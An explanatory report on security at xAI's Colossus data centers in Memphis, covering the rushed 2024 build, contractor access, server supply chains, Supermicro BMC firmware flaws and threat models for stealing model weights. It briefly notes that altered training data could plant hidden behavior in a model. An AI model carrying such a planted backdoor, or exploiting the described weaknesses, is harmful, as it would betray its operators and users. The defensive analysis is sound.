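# Security at xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis

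## What Colossus is and what there is to protect

Colossus is a group of data centers, buildings packed with specialized computers, in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company xAI started building it in 2024 to train and run Grok, its family of language models. xAI bought the chips, fitted out the buildings and ran the machines itself, so it has largely handled security itself too. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have mostly used machines that cloud companies own and maintain.

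### The buildings and their owner

Colossus is the name of two complexes. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis, where the first machines came online in the summer of 2024 after construction that xAI says took 122 days. Colossus 2 is newer and much larger, and its boundaries are less clear. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective shareholders, uses the name for data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The complex began with a property of about a million square feet in Whitehaven, a district in south Memphis, which an xAI affiliate bought in March 2025. In January 2026, Mississippi officials announced a Southaven building called MACROHARDRR as an investment of more than $20 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* (2026). *Elon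 Is Doing It Again*, by the industry analysts Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), describes two more parts of the complex: "MiniHard", a Memphis building that went up in about five months, and the "Gun Range", a newly bought plot on the Mississippi side.

The most detailed public estimates of Colossus's size are *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*, two pages that the research institute Epoch AI updates from satellite images, filings and company announcements. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would do the same work. IT power is the electrical capacity the computers need, excluding cooling.

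| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of estimate | June 16, 2026 | August 12, 2026 |
| Capacity in H100 equivalents | 276,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 340 MW | 946 MW |
| Nvidia chips | H100, H200, B200 | B200, B300 |
| Capital cost | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Projection for early 2027 | unchanged | 1,824,000 H100 equivalents, 1,531 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second in November, at 946 MW, behind a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. These estimates are too imprecise to show which site is larger. Epoch AI estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2's capacity could be anywhere from roughly 680 to 1,320 MW. Epoch AI's *Data centers*,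 an undated overview, ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW.

SpaceX's own figures are higher, but they give the rated, or "nameplate", compute capacity of all its sites together. That capacity was 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), from the news site EconoTimes, reports that it had reached 1.7 gigawatts by September 30 and that the finance chief expected 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year. The newest high-resolution image on Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2 dates from June 23, and construction has continued since, so the complex is probably larger today than the table shows.

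That growth affects security because everyone who comes to build or work at the site needs some kind of access, and somebody has to decide how much. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 doubled its capacity between October 2025 and April 2026 and doubled it again by mid-June. Throughout that time, builders and installers came and went while the data center was running. In October 2026 SpaceX was offering its own employees a 20 percent premium to spend six weeks working in Memphis or Southaven, according to an internal email that Business Insider obtained and EconoTimes summarized.

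Musk founded xAI, which owns Colossus, in March 2023, and the company took over the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026, and went public that June. SpaceX renamed the business SpaceXAI in July. In October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", SpaceX changed the name again to SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence. The business still appears as xAI in most of the public record. Epoch AI lists it as the owner of the chips at both complexes, but Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and uses part of Colossus 2.

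### What an attacker could want

The most obvious thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A huge cluster needs months to produce them, but they can be copied with a fast connection and some storage. Anyone who has the copy and enough chips can run the model. Not all weights are secret (xAI published those of Grok-1 in March 2024), so the ones that matter belong to current and unreleased systems. SpaceX told investors in June 2026 that Colossus 2 was training its next models, including Grok-5.

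Training data and code are worth stealing because they show a rival how xAI builds its models, which stays useful after any one model is out of date. The data may also contain things that users typed in private. Instead of stealing the data or code, an attacker might alter them to try to plant a hidden behavior in the finished model, and xAI may not notice for a long time.

Credentials are passwords, digital certificates and keys, and the value of each depends on what it gives access to. An API key is a secret string that lets its holder send requests to a model over the internet under someone's account, and it may allow nothing else. An administrator's login may give access to the storage that holds the weights.

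The equipment also needs protection. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the two complexes total almost $49 billion, a good part of it for chips that a thief could resell. An attacker could instead tamper with a server, before or after delivery, and leave it in place to send information out.

The chips also need constant electricity and cooling while they run. They produce heat so densely that a hall that loses its cooling has to shut down within minutes to avoid damaging its machines. Capacity can also drop without an attack. In September and October 2025, while chillers were being removed from Colossus 1 and cooling towers installed, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's usable capacity by about a quarter, from 276,000 H100 equivalents to 209,000. It restored the estimate in November.

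### Theft, unauthorized use and stoppage

Stealing weights, querying a model without permission and stopping the site are three different harms, and evidence of one is weak evidence of another.

Theft of the weights is permanent. xAI could not shut down a copy running on someone else's machines or see how it was used, and later security fixes at Memphis would not affect that copy. The thief could also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests.

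Someone who queries a model with another person's API key never gets access to the model's weights. Because the requests go through the company's servers, the company can log and filter the traffic, and can end it by revoking the key, which disables every copy of it. Until then, the intruder can run up a bill, use an unreleased model, or collect answers in bulk to train an imitation, a practice known as distillation. (Musk said in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok.) The speed of the connection and how long the key works limit the harm.

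An attacker can shut down the site without leaking any information. xAI and anyone else whose work runs there would lose computing time until the machines restart, which could take months if the attack destroyed equipment that is slow to replace.

The defenses differ too. Guards and fences protect buildings, turbines and servers but do almost nothing about an access key that an employee has posted online, and strict control of keys does not prevent a physical attack. Someone who gets into a server hall, or who has a powerful enough login, might be able to cause any of these harms, but that has to be shown in each case. A leaked API key shows that outsiders could have used a model, but not whether they could have reached the weights.

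### RAND's five security levels

For the theft of weights there is a common yardstick. In May 2024 RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Sella Nevo and colleagues ranked defenses by the most capable attacker they could be expected to stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, on the scale of one person with a few days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 should stop a professional who takes opportunities as they come, with a few weeks and up to $10,000.
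- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access; RAND's benchmark is ten experts with several months and $1 million.
- SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state hacking organizations, with about a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million.
- SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

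RAND's researchers thought SL5 was out of reach at the time and expected that a company would need help from national-security agencies to achieve it. People in the field have since come to use the scale as shorthand. Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, recommending roughly SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. A group of specialists, the SL5 Task Force, has worked on turning SL5 into requirements that a data center could meet.

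The scale concerns the secrecy of weights, so a site like Colossus could in principle reach a high level and still be easy to knock offline. A level also covers everything that protects the weights, including offices, laptops and staff in other cities, so nobody can determine it from the building alone.

### What a lab takes on when it runs its own site

Colossus is a lab-run site, meaning the AI developer itself controls the building, the staff and the machines. It is the only lab-run site among the three largest data centers that Epoch AI tracks. Amazon operates New Carlisle, and Oracle operates the site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI.

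A lab that rents from a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) shares the security work with it. The hyperscaler hires and vets the guards and technicians and decides who may enter a server hall. It buys the servers, checks their firmware (the low-level software that starts a machine) and destroys failed drives so that nobody can read them. It keeps customers' traffic separate and staffs a security operations center, where people watch cameras, doors and alarms around the clock. Outside auditors inspect much of this because thousands of customers ask for the certificates. The lab still has to look after its own accounts, code, keys and employees.

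At a lab-run site, the lab is responsible for all of the security. This can arguably be safer, because fewer companies have people inside, no landlord's employee can reach the weights, and a lab that knows exactly what it is guarding can design the site around it. The argument against it is mainly about experience. Hyperscalers have spent nearly two decades making and correcting mistakes in this business, while xAI was about a year old when work on the Memphis site began. A lab under pressure to train its next model also has no outside company with a contract that obliges it to slow down. Whether a lab-run site is safer depends on how well the lab does the work, which is hard to see from outside.

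Since 2026 xAI has been on both sides of the arrangement. To Anthropic, its tenant, it is the landlord.

### What counts as evidence

No outsider has published a full inspection of Colossus. The available information comes from a mix of sources, each useful for only some questions.

Company statements show what xAI wants people to believe and what promises others can hold it to, but not whether it kept those promises. Video from inside the site can also be limited to what xAI chooses to show, as it was when the technology site ServeTheHome filmed in Colossus 1. Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, sponsored the video, and xAI let the crew film only the Supermicro part of the system. According to Data Center Frontier, Musk and his team reviewed the footage before publication and had some of it blurred, which is sensible security practice.

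Job postings are plainer and often more useful, because the company writes them for applicants rather than critics. A posting for a night-shift guard supervisor would show that xAI intended to have one, but not whether it hired anyone or how well that person did the job.

Securities filings carry legal liability for false statements, so their hard facts are fairly dependable. SpaceX gave processor counts and megawatts for each stage of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI could check its own estimates against them. Lawyers write the passages on risk to cover whatever might go wrong, so a warning about cyberattacks is no sign that one took place. In court filings, a complaint contains one side's allegations, sworn testimony is stronger evidence, and a judge's finding is stronger still.

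Security researchers who find a flaw can usually prove that it existed on a certain day, sometimes in a way others can repeat, but they can rarely tell whether an attacker found it first. Reporters reach people and documents that nobody else does, but they depend on what those people know and want. For instance, EconoTimes readers get the internal email about Memphis assignments third-hand.

Satellite images are excellent for estimating a data center's size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them with permits and company disclosures, then uses models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost. An analyst can count the cooling units on a roof from these images, but can't see who holds a login or whether the company encrypts its model weights.

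There is no public information on many questions about Colossus, and the lack of information doesn't prove that its security is good or bad. An operator may say nothing because describing its defenses would help an intruder, or because it has no defenses it would want to describe. Similarly, a site with no known break-in may have had none, one that nobody detected, or one that the company dealt with and never announced.

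## The 122-day build of 2024 and its contractors

xAI was in a hurry because it was short of chips. It had trained Grok 2 on only 8,000 of them, as R&D World reported, and it wanted 100,000 for the next version. The quotes for a new data center ran to 18 to 24 months, which Musk later said would have meant that "losing is a certainty", according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer*. So the company decided to do the job itself and went looking for an empty factory in good condition.

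### From an empty factory to 200,000 chips

Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, a local business group that worked on the deal, told Forbes that xAI was in talks with seven or eight other sites and that Musk took about a week in March 2024 to settle on Memphis. The Electrolux factory, vacant since 2020, had 785,000 square feet under one roof, and xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* adds that the zoning already allowed a data center. The building's power supply was far too small, about 15 MW at first, so xAI rented generators and, by R&D World's account, a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. xAI leased the building from Phoenix Investors, a property company.

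Work began almost as soon as the deal was done. The earliest sign of construction that Epoch AI found in satellite images is a new road on the site on April 24. The chamber announced the project publicly at a press conference on June 5. Quartz described the supercomputer as "unbuilt" at the time, although crews had been working for at least six weeks.

Training started on July 22 at about 4:20 in the morning. Musk thanked the xAI, X and Nvidia teams and "supporting companies" in a post that Tom's Hardware (2024) reprinted, and described a cluster of 100,000 chips. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that outsiders could not tell how much of it was running. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that only a fraction was, with 25,000 chips running on August 11 and all 100,000 on September 2, when Musk announced that Colossus was online.

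xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, and here the dates disagree by more than two months. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 92 days for the doubling. Counted from the September launch, 92 days end in the first days of December, which agrees with the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*, where the figure of 200,000 carries the date December 4. But the timeline on xAI's own page puts the doubling in February 2025, and so does Epoch AI, which dates it to February 17, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. Power may explain part of the gap. The city's utility was still working to meet xAI's initial requests when the company announced its expansion, as Jessica Mathews (2025) reported for Fortune in January. A plausible guess is that the chips were in the building by December and all in use by February.

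### What the 122 days and the 19 days measure

In a September 2 post quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk wrote that the team brought the cluster online "this weekend" and that the work took 122 days "from start to finish". Counting back 122 days from that Labor Day weekend, August 31 to September 2, gives a start between May 1 and May 3. Musk didn't say what happened then, but the timeline on xAI's page covers "276 days from groundbreak", from May 2024 to February 2025, which fits a groundbreaking in early May. The 122 days therefore most likely run from the groundbreaking to the weekend when all 100,000 chips came online. NVIDIA (2024) also gives 122 days for building the facility and the supercomputer together.

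Other pairs of dates give other lengths:

| Start | Finish | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Early May: groundbreaking (xAI) | Labor Day weekend: 100,000 chips online (Musk) | 122 |
| April 24: new road on the site (Epoch AI) | September 2: 100,000 chips online | 131 |
| Early May: groundbreaking | July 22: training starts (Musk) | about 81 |
| June 5: public announcement | August 8: Colossus "live" (Greater Memphis Chamber) | 64 |

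The chamber's page says that Colossus went live on August 8, "just 122 days after the announcement", which can't be right, because the chamber made the announcement on June 5. One other reading fits the calendar, since March 22, around the time xAI chose Memphis, was exactly 122 days before the first training on July 22. The match looks like a coincidence, because those dates contradict both the weekend given in Musk's post and the May groundbreaking on xAI's page.

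xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days inside a building whose walls and roof had been there for over a decade. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) therefore overstates the work when it says xAI erected Colossus 1 "from scratch" in that time. Musk gives the existing building as the reason the schedule was possible.

The 19 days fall within the 122. Nvidia counts them from when the first rack (a cabinet of servers) reached the floor to when training began. If Nvidia means the training that began on July 22, the first rack arrived around July 3, two months after groundbreaking. In October 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the entire 100,000-chip machine took 19 days to set up, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. Epoch AI's estimate of 25,000 chips in mid-August doesn't fit that claim. xAI probably began training on the first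 part of the cluster and kept adding racks for another six weeks, so installers were working in the building during training for about a third of the 122 days.

### The secret address

When a reporter asked at the June press conference where the supercomputer would be, Townsend answered that "due to global security concerns, we are not at liberty to identify the location". Earlier, officials of the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had signed nondisclosure agreements before xAI briefed them. The utility's spokeswoman confirmed this in Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer*, a September 2024 report by NPR's Dara Kerr. According to Forbes, city council members complained that xAI, the chamber, the utilities and contractors had negotiated the whole deal under such agreements. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the councilwoman whose district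 includes the site, learned of the deal from the evening news.

The address stayed secret for about a day. On June 6 the Commercial Appeal, a Memphis newspaper, asked in a headline whether xAI was coming to the Electrolux site. By September Kerr had reported the acreage, the landlord and the number of gas turbines she saw outside. The Information reported that employees of a competing data center company flew over the building several times in a propeller plane to photograph the turbines and look for clues about the cooling.

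xAI probably couldn't have kept the site's location secret. A factory the size of 13 football fields with a row of turbines beside it is visible from the road, the air and orbit, and an attacker able to threaten a data center can find one. Secrecy about the address would have been useful for the few weeks before the chips arrived, when the site was presumably least protected. xAI had it for most of that time, as crews worked from April to early June without public attention. Secrecy about the inside of a building is easier to keep and more useful. The nondisclosure agreements may have helped there, although they only let xAI sue people who talk and don't establish whether those people are trustworthy.

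The agreements also excluded people who posed no threat. NPR asked the utility for its seven contracts with xAI, but the utility refused because the request did not come from a Tennessee citizen. The council had no chance to ask questions before the deal was settled.

### Who worked there, and who checked them

Nobody seems to have published a head count for the 2024 build, and the three available figures for jobs in Memphis don't provide one. The utility mentioned 300 jobs in 2024, without saying whether they were temporary or permanent. The chamber promises more than 500 in the first phase on its page. In 2026 the company said on its Memphis X account that it employed "almost 3,000 locally", from electricians and engineers to cooks and construction workers, as quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site*. That figure covers a much larger operation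 two years later and may exclude contractors' employees.

The contractors on site called the job "Project Colossus", according to Forbes, and xAI says it works with local firms. Besides the building trades, the July post credits staff from X and Nvidia. Dell and Supermicro supplied the server racks, and the rented generators and chillers probably came with technicians from the rental companies. The number of people each company sent isn't public.

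Two job postings show how xAI has organized construction since the 2024 build. xAI's *Construction Superintendent* (2026), from April, is for an employee who schedules and supervises structural contractors, their subcontractors and the crews on site. SpaceXSI's *Construction Superintendent, Electrical* describes the same job supervising the people who pull cable and install switchgear and generators. xAI's own staff therefore direct the work, while much of the labor comes from other firms. The arrangement was probably similar in 2024, but the postings can't prove it.

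There appears to be no public rule for screening contractors' workers at Colossus, in 2024 or now. The closest is the April posting, which requires the superintendent to pass a background check before starting and another every year, and to take a drug test before starting and random drug and alcohol tests afterwards. It mentions no checks on the contractors' crews. xAI may well have included a screening rule in its contracts, as large industrial clients often do. But an ordinary background check looks for things like a criminal record or a false identity, and someone recently recruited by a foreign intelligence service would normally have neither.

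### How a building site weakens security

Guards at a finished data center can work from a short list of people, most of whom they know by sight. On a building site the list changes every week as concrete crews leave, electricians and pipefitters arrive, and each subcontractor brings its own workers, some for a few days. The operator usually knows the contractor and the contractor knows the subcontractor, but only the subcontractor has met the workers, so the screening is no better than the hiring practices of the least careful firm in the chain.

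Construction contractors need to get nearly everywhere. They carry tools and large boxes, open ceilings and floors, and keep doors open for deliveries. The operators of a running server hall can require one person per badge, escorts for visitors and bag searches. On a building site the same rules would slow the work severely, so site managers tend to relax them, and a stranger in a safety vest attracts no attention.

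During construction, crews also install the systems that will later protect the site. They run the network cable before there is a network to monitor, and mount the cameras before they record anything. Technicians set up the computers that control pumps, chillers and circuit breakers, often with the supplier's default password and a remote connection for support, both of which they are supposed to remove later. Anything an intruder adds at this stage is difficult to find afterwards, because monitoring software generally treats the network's initial state as normal, including any foreign device already connected.

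The last difficulty is that construction continued after the servers began to arrive. In a slower project, the builders can finish a hall and leave before anything valuable comes in. At Colossus, the first racks arrived about two months after groundbreaking, while much of the cluster was still to come. Until training began on July 22, there were no weights from Colossus training to steal, so the main dangers were theft of chips and the planting of a device or software for later use. After that, the weights of the model in training could also be stolen. In August, Kerr still saw workers digging around the building and construction trucks coming and going. These workers were outside, which is much less worrying than a crew in a server hall, but there is no public account of who was inside.

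### Cleaning up after the builders

Operators have three main remedies for these problems. They work best in a fixed order, because cleaning a server is pointless while strangers can still walk up to it.

Staff who had no part in the construction first check the building against its drawings, accounting for every cable, cabinet and device. Anything not on the drawings has to be explained or removed. This depends on good drawings, which the superintendent in xAI's 2026 job posting has to keep by marking up plans during the work and making "as-built" records of what the crews installed. A crew racing to finish may leave these records incomplete.

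The operator then re-keys the site. It changes the locks, cancels every badge from the construction period and issues new ones to people who still need them. It also sets new passwords on the control systems, issues new digital certificates and ends suppliers' remote connections. In a former factory, changing the locks also shuts out anyone who kept a key from when the plant made appliances.

Finally, the operator can erase the machines and reinstall all their software from copies whose origin it has verified. This has to include the firmware, because malicious code hidden there can survive a new operating system. The job would be large at Colossus. Data Center Frontier describes servers with eight chips each and racks with eight servers, so 100,000 chips amount to about 12,500 servers in nearly 1,600 racks. Software can automate most of the work, and the operator can rebuild the racks in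 batches, but downtime is expensive. Epoch AI put the cost of the 100,000-chip stage at $5.3 billion, which over five years comes to almost $3 million for each day the whole cluster is idle.

A rebuild will not remove extra hardware hidden inside a server. To find it, someone has to open machines and compare them with a trusted sample, and at this scale nobody opens all of them. xAI does not appear to have said whether it took any of these steps at Colossus 1.

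### Did the speed cost security?

There is a reasonable case that the speed of the build weakened security. A team racing to start training can put off installing a camera, changing an old password or checking a subcontractor, because none of these omissions stops the computers as a missing pump would. The 19 days between the first rack and the first training run left little time to inspect the hall or the servers thoroughly. xAI says that it "questioned everything, removed whatever was unnecessary", but doesn't say what it removed.

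xAI's use of turbines without air permits is weak evidence about its security, though critics could cite it as a precedent. The company ran at least 18 of them beside the factory, and Kerr attributed the lack of permits partly to the rush. But the county health department said it had no authority over mobile turbines that stay in one place for less than a year, so xAI may have knowingly used a gap in the rules. A firm that is impatient with regulators might also still be strict about protecting its own chips.

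Defenders of the build can answer that contractors build nearly everyone's data centers. Union officials quoted by Fortune (2026) estimate that data centers account for at least 40 percent of their members' hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for one electricians' local in the Washington area. The same electrician may well work for Amazon one year and for a rival the next. Colossus was therefore not unusual in being built by outsiders. The short schedule is still a concern, because a rushed operator is tempted to skip the work a careful one does after the builders leave and before the first training run.

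Building quickly may have helped security for the first 100,000 chips by keeping strangers on site for four months instead of two years, though it also puts more people in the building at once, which makes each of them harder to watch. But the builders didn't leave after 122 days. xAI doubled the cluster, added another 30,000 chips by July 2025, replaced the cooling that autumn and was still finishing a substation. Epoch AI's images show that work complete in February 2026, nearly 22 months after the first road. That is about as long as the conventional build Musk had rejected, and Colossus was running for most of that time.

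The speed of the build probably weakened security in the summer of 2024, mainly by leaving less time for checks. Nobody outside the company can say by how much, or whether xAI made up for it later. No breach from the construction period is public. This is weak evidence against stolen chips or sabotage, which xAI would have noticed but might not have disclosed. It is much weaker evidence against a hidden device or a copied login, because whoever was responsible would have tried to avoid detection.

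## Servers bought directly from Supermicro and Dell

Two American manufacturers, Dell and Supermicro, supplied the servers for Colossus 1. On June 19, 2024, Musk wrote on X that Dell was assembling half of the racks. When another user asked about the other half, he replied "SMC", short for Super Micro Computer, according to The Star's *Dell, Super Micro providing server racks for xAI's supercomputer* (2024). Both manufacturers dealt with xAI directly, with no cloud company in between, so xAI was responsible for checking the machines.

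### What the makers delivered

If Supermicro and Dell split the order evenly, each would have supplied about 6,250 servers for the first 100,000 chips. But Musk was describing a plan, and Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that nobody had explained how the two companies would divide the clusters. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large supercomputers, still puts "half" in quotation marks. The split may not hold for the servers xAI added later.

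More is public about Supermicro's half of the servers than about Dell's because ServeTheHome filmed a sponsored tour in the autumn of 2024. Kennedy (2024) reports in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* that the liquid-cooled servers hold Nvidia H100 chips and that each rack has its own pump unit. Eight racks form a group of 512 chips, and the groups fill four halls of about 25,000 chips each.

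Each of a server's eight chips has its own Nvidia network card, which carries 400 gigabits per second. A ninth connection links the server's CPUs to a different network, and slower lines carry the commands for managing the machines. At 400 gigabits per second, a server can send a terabyte, about the size of some large models' weights, to its neighbor in 20 seconds, so speed inside the building is no obstacle to a thief. xAI could limit or notice a large copy at the connection to the outside world.

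The storage servers matter more for theft than their number suggests because they hold complete copies of the weights. During training, the weights are spread over the memory of many machines, but the system regularly saves full copies, called checkpoints, to storage. Almost every storage server Kennedy saw was a Supermicro, running software from several vendors. Lockwood attributes the storage to the software company VAST Data and notes that a competitor, DDN, has also claimed to have provided it. If the servers Kennedy saw were representative, Supermicro's share of the most sensitive machines is well above half.

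### What the filmed tour showed

Kennedy visited Memphis twice, once in August 2024 while crews were still building. His film shows racks, pumps, water pipes, power cables and the Tesla batteries outside that smooth the cluster's rapid swings in power use. He couldn't open a server because the servers were being used for training, so his pictures of the inside show a prototype from a trade fair the year before.

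A nondisclosure agreement prevented the disclosure of details such as the power draw and pump sizes, according to Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster*. xAI's blurring left the Supermicro servers mostly visible. Kennedy writes that he was deliberately vague in places.

The film revealed which line of servers Colossus uses, so an attacker could buy a similar machine and look for flaws in it at leisure. But Supermicro advertises the same information, and its Colossus page lists two variants of the liquid-cooled server. The figures withheld from the film would mainly interest competitors and anyone planning to disrupt the cooling or power. Withholding them was sensible, and what the film did show probably did little harm.

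### Bought or leased?

xAI probably bought the servers of 2024 outright, but it leases some of its newer equipment. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing disclosed more than $20 billion in lease obligations to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. The leases began in October 2025, when an xAI subsidiary called CTC signed an agreement with Valor for Nvidia chips, as crypto.news reports, citing Fortune.

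By then the first machines at Colossus 1 had been running for more than a year and xAI was filling Colossus 2, so the leases most likely cover Colossus 2. CTC's name also suggests this, since Lockwood records that a company called CTC Properties bought the Whitehaven land for that complex. The leases could still include older machines, because SpaceX treated some of the deals as failed sale-leasebacks. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment, which may already be running, and rents it back. Accountants call the deal "failed" when the seller keeps so much control that it doesn't count as a sale, and they treat the money as a loan. This treatment may be why Epoch AI still lists xAI as the owner of the chips at both complexes.

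Physical access to the servers matters more for security than legal ownership, and a financing firm normally has no staff in the server hall. Ownership becomes relevant when a lease ends, because if the equipment goes back to its owner, xAI has to erase the drives and every other chip that stores data before it leaves the building.

### From the factory to the rack

Before it held any of Grok's weights, one of Kennedy's Supermicro servers was assembled from circuit boards, processors and power supplies made by many suppliers, many of them in Asia. Someone at a board factory could add a component or load altered software onto a chip. The server maker tests incoming parts, but mostly to see whether they work, so it could miss a well-made implant that leaves the machine working. This attack takes skill, patience and someone inside the factory, so the concern is mainly about states, the attackers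 that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against.

Supermicro then assembled the server, installed its basic software and tested it. At this stage, one dishonest employee with the right access could alter thousands of machines in the same way. The main check is Supermicro's own quality control, so the company best placed to tamper with the server also inspects it. A buyer can send its own inspectors to the factory, and a customer ordering thousands of servers has the bargaining power to insist on this.

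A driver or warehouse worker could open a crate of servers in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show American intelligence agents opening parcels of network equipment, installing implants and resealing the boxes. Shippers rely on seals, tracking and serial numbers, which are better at stopping ordinary theft than professional tampering. Musk's remark that Dell was "assembling" racks suggests that the servers traveled in finished racks, which are harder to open unnoticed than single boxes.

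In Memphis, installers connected the rack to power, coolant and the network, and had the same chances to tamper with it as the construction crews. The installers' employers are not all known. Kennedy describes a surge of experts from different companies building the system together, and Lockwood couldn't establish what part Supermicro or Dell played.

After delivery, only xAI could check the servers. In an acceptance test, the operator compares each machine's parts with the order and checks that its built-in software matches a known good copy. Some makers, including Dell, offer a digitally signed list of the parts in each server when it left the factory, which is much harder to fake than a sticker. If the racks arrived between early July and early September, xAI received roughly 200 servers a day. That is too many to inspect by hand, but a program can check the parts and software versions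 of thousands of servers in a few hours. xAI must have tested whether the machines could train a model, but such a test finds broken parts and would miss nearly all deliberate tampering.

### The small computer inside each server

A server has separate firmware on its main board, drives, network cards and Nvidia chips. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system, and security programs running on the main system usually can't detect it.

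The firmware that deserves the most attention runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's main board with its own processor, memory and network connection. It stays on whenever the server has power, even if the main system is off. Administrators use it to remotely restart the machine, read its temperature, see its screen or install a new operating system. Running 12,500 servers without these controllers would be impractical, but anyone who takes one over can do everything an administrator can do with it.

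To prevent that, Supermicro gives each controller a unique password and digitally signs its firmware so that the controller can reject updates from anyone else. Researchers at the security company Binarly repeatedly found ways around the signature check. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed a flaw that let a controller accept altered firmware as genuine. That September, Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that Binarly had bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly then bypassed the next set of fixes.

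Supermicro released a third set of fixes in January 2026, and this one worked, according to Ivanov (2026) in *Have you patched?*. But he cautioned that Supermicro was still using the same signing keys. He also noted that on one of the two boards Binarly examined, the new check ran in a less protected part of the controller, where an attacker who already had full control of the controller might switch the check off.

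Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* says that an attacker who exploits such a flaw can reach the server's main operating system, stay there through restarts of the controller and spread to other machines. However, the attacker first needs access to the controller. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rates each of the two flaws fixed in 2026 at 7.2 out of 10, assuming an attacker who already has high-level access. Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use. In July 2026 the company fixed another controller flaw, which allows an attacker with a valid login to run code. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) lists it at 8.8.

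These flaws matter more at a site as large as Colossus than in a small office, because an attack that works on one machine works on every machine with the same board and firmware, and a short program can repeat it thousands of times. A malicious update could steal data. It could also leave the servers unable to start, and technicians might then have to repair them one by one. The separate management network is the main protection, provided few people can log in to it and it has no route from the internet. Kennedy saw the network but doesn't describe who has access.

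Splitting the order between Supermicro and Dell helps a little, because Dell's controllers, called iDRAC, run different software, and an attack written for Supermicro's wouldn't work on them. Dell has also had to patch serious flaws in iDRAC, so xAI has two sets of updates to follow. All the servers use Nvidia's standard eight-chip boards, so a flaw in Nvidia's firmware could affect both companies' servers.

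No public evidence shows that anyone has used these flaws at Colossus. Supermicro's bulletin lists more than 100 affected boards but doesn't name customers, and a site's exposure depends on its exact boards and installed updates. The first servers at Colossus 1 went into service before the January 2025 fix. If their boards were affected, xAI had to update them while they were in use, and again each time Binarly got past a fix.

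### The spy-chip report and the smuggling case

Supermicro's reputation also suffers from an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek report that Chinese military operatives had hidden tiny chips on its motherboards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro later said that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. Such an attack is possible, but the evidence that this one happened is thin. The report appeared more than four years before Musk founded xAI and has no known connection to Colossus.

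The evidence in the 2026 criminal case is firmer because one defendant has admitted guilt. In March, American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment, which alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. A shipping firm repacked machines in unmarked boxes for the trip to China.

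The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

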